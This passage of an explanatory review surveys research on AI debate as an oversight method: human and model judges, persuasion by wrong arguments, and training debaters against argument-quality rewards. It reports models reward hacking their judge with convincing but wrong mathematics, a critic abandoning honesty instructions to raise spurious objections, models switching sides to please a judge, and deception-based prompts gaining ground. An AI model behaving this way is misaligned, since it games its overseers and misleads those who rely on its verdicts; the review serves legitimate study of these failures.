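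| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Of the five changes, only the three large gains are statistically significant. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.) In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it.

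The two conditions failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the result. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis and warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law.

The transcripts suggest that the critic helped by pointing the judge to something she could check, so she didn't have to decide which side had argued better overall. On a programming problem, the critic could name an input on which the proposed program fails, and the judge could work through that input. With a useful critic, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

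Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. That doesn't refute the theory that back-and-forth exposes lies, because some questions take more rounds to settle than others. A failing input can settle a programming question in one reply, while the dispute about prime numbers takes about 30 rounds.

### People who start with an opinion

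A judge often has an opinion before the debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, before and after hearing one or two copies of GPT-4o argue. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The models could consult and cite relevant sources.

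Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The consultancy sessions also suggest how much more persuasive a correct argument is when nobody answers it. A consultant arguing for the right answer won over participants who had started out wrong 75% of the time, while one arguing for the wrong answer won over participants who had started out right 51% of the time. Someone who disagrees at first is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be persuaded when the consultant is right as when it is wrong, so being persuaded would raise her confidence in the consultant's answer from 50% to only 60%.

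Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges personas with the same kinds of background and belief as the human participants. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for model judges without personas. The original labels came from published research that may have been in the models' training data, so some of this accuracy could come from training rather than from the debates.

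*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in one experiment, which used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered each question and then talked to a model that argued for one of the two possible answers. When the model disagreed with participants who never learned whether they had been right, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was correct and 48% of the time if it was wrong.

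The correct arguments themselves seem to have made the difference, rather than people who were wrong holding their views less firmly. Other participants, who saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer, adopted correct answers no more often than wrong ones (25% against 32%). However, in participants' first conversations, the gap was small and not statistically significant (65% against 59%). Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found what they describe as limited evidence that true positions have an advantage.

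Wrong arguments were also persuasive in absolute terms. In the last round of the same experiment, the model always argued against correct answers that participants had given with an average confidence of 95%. It still talked participants out of those answers in 42% of conversations. If better arguments for the correct answers existed, nobody in these conversations was there to make them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on obscure scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

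Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, but did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain with debate is less impressive than it looks because participants chose between two statements, so tossing a coin after the debate would also have raised their accuracy, to 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50% and could not have improved by guessing. If judges merely picked the better argument, an accuracy of 57.6% would correspond to a d of about 0.27, far below the advantage in the debates about science-fiction stories.

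Several judges together did better. When groups of people gave more weight to some votes than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline was not quite statistically significant. Both models answered most of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had more correct answers that a bad argument could change than wrong answers that a good one could fix.

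In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions might be more persuasive, other things being equal, although the pattern reversed in diverse panels. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one debater presented its case moved people's verdicts towards that side, whether or not it was right.

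### Winning the debate and scoring well

All these experiments measure verdicts, which depend on persuasiveness. One study suggests that a debater can win the verdict without making the better argument.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked whether models argue better for positions they believe. Their reason was that a debater who believes a wrong answer isn't lying when it defends that answer, and may argue for it as well as an opponent argues for the truth.

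The researchers began with 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether someone should break the law to keep a promise. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times, took its most common answer, and checked that it gave the same answer when they reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, passed this check. A consistent answer isn't necessarily a belief, and the researchers call this way of measuring belief relatively weak.

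In some of the debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own view. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no description.

The models then debated in pairs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the character in the description. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, so the fairer results come from debates in which both wrote at the same time and the researchers swapped the order of their arguments. In these debates, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view than against it.

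To compare quality, the researchers took arguments that the same model had written on the same question, some for its own view and some against it. They showed these in pairs to another model, GPT-5-chat, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat chose the better argument in each pair on relevance to the issue as a whole, clarity and support from evidence, and judged which attacked the other side more.

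For all four models, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. The models still won more often when they argued for their own view.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, whose length and detail a reader may mistake for quality. They note that it is unclear whether this applies to language models.

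A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. In the simultaneous debates, the judge took the same side of a question in 84.5% of its judgments on average, regardless of who was arguing. If models from different companies tend to have similar moral views, a debater who argued for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too, and could win with an ordinary argument. A debater on the unpopular side would have had to explain more, cite more evidence and attack what the judge already believed, and GPT-5-chat may have rewarded that extra work.

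One could test this by recording the judge's position on each question before the debate and looking only at questions where it differed from the debater's. If models still won more often when arguing for their own positions, agreement between judge and debater could not be the reason. Using the same model for the verdicts and the quality ratings would also help, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5-chat may rate arguments differently. The study had no human judges.

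The questions had no correct answers, so the results can't show whether better arguments belong to correct answers. If the same pattern appeared on factual questions, and the models' own answers were usually right, d would be negative for clarity and relevance. A judge who followed those ratings would do worse than chance. But a model may argue differently against a fact it knows than against a moral opinion it tends to express, because it may be unable to find real evidence against the fact.

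### Comparing scores with the truth

The most direct test would be to rate the arguments for both answers to factual questions and count how often the argument for the correct answer scores higher. Two studies come close to doing this.

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) explicitly make the verdict depend on arguments. A language model builds an argumentation framework (Dung's is the simplest example) for a claim, and formal reasoning over that framework supports the decision about whether the claim is true. This is meant to let people see what a verdict is based on and challenge it.

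An invented example shows how a method of this kind could use ratings of strength. Suppose one argument supports a claim with strength s and another attacks it with strength a, both between 0 and 1. The program gives the claim a score of

0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a)

and accepts it if the score is above 0.5. Take the false claim that staying wins half the time in the Monty Hall problem. If the model gives the argument from two closed doors a strength of 0.8 and the argument from the host's knowledge 0.6, the claim scores 0.6 and the program accepts it. Someone who understands the problem could contest the 0.6. Raising it to 0.9 lowers the claim's score to 0.45, and the program rejects it.

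This program accepts a claim exactly when the argument for it is stronger than the argument against it, so its accuracy on claims with known answers would measure how often the stronger argument supports the correct answer. But high accuracy could be misleading if the same model writes and rates the arguments. A model that can already identify the correct answer may score that side higher for that reason. A fair comparison would measure how much the arguments improve accuracy over the same model's verdicts without them.

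Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) propose almost exactly the missing test in *The Confident Liar*. One model argues for an answer, another looks for faults in the argument, and a third decides. A separate model rates the first two on how well they justify their claims, how well they use evidence and whether they follow instructions. The researchers plan to check whether high ratings go with correct answers in essay marking, mathematics and factual questions, and to look for wrong answers with highly rated reasoning.

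So far Keramati and colleagues have results only for essay marking, and these compare the ratings with the model's confidence, not with correct answers. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote it. The average correlation was 0.34 for the model that argued for a mark and 0.18 for the one that criticised it. Even these may be too high, because they tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each type of rating.

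Researchers could run the missing test on transcripts of debates about hidden stories. Raters would score each side's arguments on dimensions such as relevance and sufficiency without seeing the story or the correct answer. Calculating d for each dimension would then show which dimensions, if any, help identify the correct answer. Raters could also score the opening arguments separately from the full debates. If d were near zero for the openings and large for the full debates, the judge would be learning from the replies, and rating single arguments would not be a good substitute for hearing both sides.

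## Training models to produce highly rated arguments

A developer who can rate arguments can also use the ratings as a reward to train a model to write arguments that score highly. The ratings will then help a judge only if arguments for correct answers still tend to score higher when debaters are aiming for high scores. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt this. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

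Suppose a teacher notices that longer essays tend to be better, because students who know more have more to write. If she announces that she will mark by length, students who know little will pad their essays, and length will no longer be a usable proxy for quality.

### The best of 16 arguments

A mild version of the problem arises whenever someone picks the highest-rated of several arguments. Suppose a model writes 16 arguments for one answer, and a program submits the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Because raters make mistakes, the winning argument is probably better than the others but has also probably benefited more from rating errors.

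If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then

expected quality = (share of the score variance that is quality) × score

where both are distances from the mean, in standard deviations of the score. If half the variance is error, the winner's expected quality is 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.88. The other 0.88 is error in its favour.

| Arguments to choose from | Average score of the best | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
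|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Choosing from more arguments always yields a better one here, but the score rises more than the quality does, and this gap grows with the number of arguments.

Choosing from more arguments can also make the result worse if some flaws raise the score more than good reasons do. Suppose one argument in 100 contains a false statistic that adds 5 standard deviations to its score. The chance that at least one argument contains it is 15% among 16 arguments and over 99% among 500, and an argument that contains it will nearly always win. Training can do more damage than selecting from what the model already writes, because it makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well, and the false statistic could end up in every argument.

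In a debate, both sides can generate several arguments and submit the best. Suppose the correct side's arguments score half a standard deviation higher on average. If each side has one argument and there is no noise in the scoring, the correct side scores higher 64% of the time. If both submit their best of 16, both averages rise by 1.77 standard deviations and the gap between them stays the same. But the best of 16 varies about half as much as a single argument, so luck matters less, and the correct side scores higher about 75% of the time. If only the side with the wrong answer picks from 16, that figure falls to about 13%.

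This fits the experiments of Khan and colleagues, in which selecting persuasive arguments helped judges who heard a debate and misled judges who heard a consultant. But the calculation assumes that flaws in the scoring help both sides equally, and a false statistic may be more useful to a debater defending a wrong answer.

### A model that rates its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind started from the idea that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. Using argument quality as the reward, they trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to write highly rated arguments about moral dilemmas, then tested its moral judgment on other material.

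A larger Gemma model found the dilemmas in four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. Its instructions give the example of a man who steals a loaf of bread because he has no legal way to feed a starving child. The larger model also wrote each dilemma as logical formulas, and a program checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both. This check was meant to rule out easy compromises, and it can't determine which duty matters more. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, to make 780 prompts.

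The small model generated eight answers to each prompt, then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. Its instructions listed the fifteen dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues and required it to assess all of them before choosing a winner on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall. Only the overall verdict counted towards the reward, and if it changed when the order was reversed, the pair was treated as a tie.

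To convert the comparisons into scores, the researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. If two arguments have strengths a and b, the probability that the first wins is

e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + νe<sup>b</sup>)

where ν is a number greater than 1. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from answers that were longer than the rest of their group. Training made an answer more likely if it beat the average of the other seven, and less likely if it fell short.

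### How good the rater was

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the rater on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that crowd workers had already rated for IBM. When the small model chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the pair was presented, its choice matched the crowd's 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93.3% where the crowd's preference was strongest and 55.0% where the crowd was nearly indifferent.

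The researchers conclude that their rater judges argument quality like human annotators. This slightly overstates the result, because the 78.5% agreement rate excludes the third of pairs on which the model reversed its verdict or declared a tie. Deciding those pairs at random would lower agreement to about 69%. The researchers also report that a version of Gemma with about 31 billion parameters agreed with each of the three experts behind the 2017 corpus about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but this model never supplied the reward.

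Because the same model wrote and rated the arguments, training also changed the rater. It agreed with the crowd about equally often before and after training on pairs that it could settle both times, but the share of pairs it couldn't settle rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

Validating the rater on human-written arguments also could not have shown what it would reward in the model's writing. On human-written arguments, the rater's overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often. But on the model's arguments, the overall verdict correlated most strongly with the verdict on dialectic (0.94) and least with the verdict on rhetoric (0.53).

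### From "because" to "must"

The model saw every dilemma twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers. It had learned to write its answers like verdicts. In an early answer about the death penalty, it gave a reason why a person has unconditional worth, "because it is a rational agent", while in a late one it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

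"Must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Longer answers explain much of the increase, which shrinks to 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for length. Of all the style features the researchers measured, "must" and "should" had the strongest association with reward. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common overall, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the new style decisive rather than dogmatic. The style appeared under all five ethical frameworks.

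This result is strange for a reward that includes sufficiency, because an argument for one of two conflicting duties needs reasons and replies to objections, which writers often introduce with "because" and "although". But a text can give reasons without either word, so the counts don't prove that the arguments got worse. No person rated the arguments to check whether they had improved.

The answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty applied only to answers that were longer than others in the same group, so it had no effect when all eight answers in a group grew together.

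### Fewer order flips, no better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used three existing tests to compare the model before and after training. The first consists of ambiguous moral choices, and they counted how often the model's verdict changed when the two options swapped places. The second consists of posts from people who want advice about a personal conflict. The model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the narrator no matter which party tells the story. In the third, the model has to pick the correct moral of a fable from five options.

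| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Order flips on ambiguous choices | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its judgment did not improve. The "consistency" in the paper's title refers to the fall in order flips. The model still contradicted itself in 44% of cases, almost as often as before. An example of such a contradiction would be telling each of two quarrelling neighbours that the other is to blame.

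Order flips are also easy to reduce without training. Adding four randomly chosen worked examples to the untrained model's prompt reduced flips to 4.3%, lower than training did. But with the same kind of prompt, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts. Someone who used order flips as a proxy for good moral judgment would have chosen this version over both the original model and the trained one.

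De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, often whatever the user has just asserted. The training did not penalise false premises. They haven't tested this explanation.

The study used one small model and ran each version of the training once. Two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, produced the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely. All the questions were moral ones, and even the fables each have only one official moral, which a thoughtful reader might dispute. No version used a different rater or kind of reward, so the three-point drop on fables could be a side effect of training on moral essays rather than of rewarding argument quality. The results still show that a model can get much better at one apparent sign of sound judgment without judging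 any better.

### Convincing a judge of a wrong answer

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the right one. The researchers keep the right answers out of training, reward the model for convincing a judge, and check whether accuracy rises along with the reward. If the reward rises because the model has found errors in the judge's assessments, they call this *reward hacking*.

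In Zhou's (2026) experiment with school mathematics problems, as summarised in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), training led the judge to approve more answers, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted the same errors, so replacing the judge would not have solved the problem. Zhou also saw the effect without training, when choosing the best of several answers to programming and competition mathematics problems.

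A judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, so the approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 minus the accuracy. A judge can overrate a model by at most 5 percentage points if the model is right 95% of the time, but by up to 60 points if it is right 40% of the time. Hard questions, on which people most need help from a judge, therefore leave the most room for reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the problem most fully in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted on each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. At first the model got better at mathematics. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge became worse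 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

By then, the model was relying on tactics that persuaded the judge without solving the problem. The judge had also become less careful. Its written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often repeated the model's steps instead of testing them.

Human judges can also be misled. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and others, who found that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

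Kenton and colleagues found that reward hacking set in faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one than when it saw one solution at a time. A correct solution could have exposed a wrong one, but the judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness. Making the model present its solutions in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

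### Training against an opponent

In the debate version of the experiment, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. If the solution's author got a reward of 0.75, the critic got 0.25. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in stability matters more, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

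Kenton and colleagues got this result only after limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A drawback of the word limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

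Training largely overrode the critic's instructions to be honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The author also stopped following its instructions. When told to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems correctly instead, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

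In another experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

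Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less reassuring results. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. The experiment shows that debate can improve a model's answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may suit a developer who needs only the answers, but not someone who relies on the judge to identify the right one.

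*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is mainly concerned with the judge's accuracy. Models debated questions about stories hidden from the judge. Each debater had to defend its assigned answer, right or wrong, and training rewarded it for winning. The judge became more accurate as a result. The models are now old, but the experiment is early evidence that training debaters to win can help a judge who hears both sides.

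### Persuasion compared with truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, went further and argued that persuasion can be a better target than truth. They also used debates about hidden stories, but improved the debaters' instructions rather than the models themselves. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each round of debates they dropped the lower-scoring half of each family, and a language model wrote new versions of the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations. (One family, of deliberately inept tactics, evolved the other way as a control.)

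In the persuasion condition, the researchers kept instructions that won debates, whether or not the answer was right. In the other condition, they kept pairs of debaters if the judge reached the correct answer. They then measured the *generalisation gap*, which is how much less accurate the judge was on new questions than on the ones used during selection. The gap was smaller for persuasion in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.94 percentage points.

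The largest difference came from the smallest model with only three questions. The truth condition selected debaters by their results on those questions, so some would have survived by luck and done worse on new questions. The persuasion condition didn't use the correct answers, so it had less opportunity to overfit to them. With 100 questions, the persuasion condition was ahead by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, while the truth condition was ahead by 1.6 for the middle one.

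A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a debater whose judge is right half the time on both old and new questions has no gap. More usefully, Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on new questions. In one set of debates, instructions with higher win rates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. The deliberately inept instructions probably account for some of this correlation, since they would be expected to do badly on both measures.

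The study is therefore decent evidence that optimising for persuasion need not harm accuracy, at least when both sides can speak and the pressure is mild. It is weaker evidence that doing so teaches better reasoning. In the example the researchers plot, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations. The researchers warn against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

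### When a reply makes a false claim costly

An opponent who exposes false claims reduces the average benefit of making them. Suppose the false statistic that adds 5 standard deviations to an argument's score instead lowers it by 5 when the opponent exposes it. With no opponent, the debater gains 5 every time, so training makes such claims more common. If the opponent exposes half of them, the debater breaks even. If she exposes nine out of ten, he loses 4 on average, and training makes them rarer.

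Comparing two arguments doesn't have this effect if neither can answer the other. That may be why De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament did not improve the model's judgment, and why reward hacking happened faster when Kenton and colleagues had their judge compare solutions. In both cases, an argument could win with a false premise that no one pointed out.

The judge also has to distinguish objections that identify real errors from bluffs. If she believes every objection, a debater loses as much for a true statistic as for a false one, and his opponent learns to object to everything, much as the critic did in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. This is less likely when claims can be checked and the judge checks them. She can look up a quotation, redo a step in a calculation or run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but she has no comparable way to check whether compassion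 outweighs obedience to the law.

A weak judge can check less, and reward hacking came sooner when Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it answered. The critic began making up errors and misquoting the solution. Letting the solution's author reply made up for much of the loss, and training with the weakened judge then produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply.

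It is uncertain how far this would apply to people judging a much more capable model. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four kinds of oversight in which debate was the most successful for a given difference in ability, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers could also check results against an answer key, so they noticed that an early version of the critic was winning by writing more and added a word limit. Without an answer key, they would not have noticed the problem.
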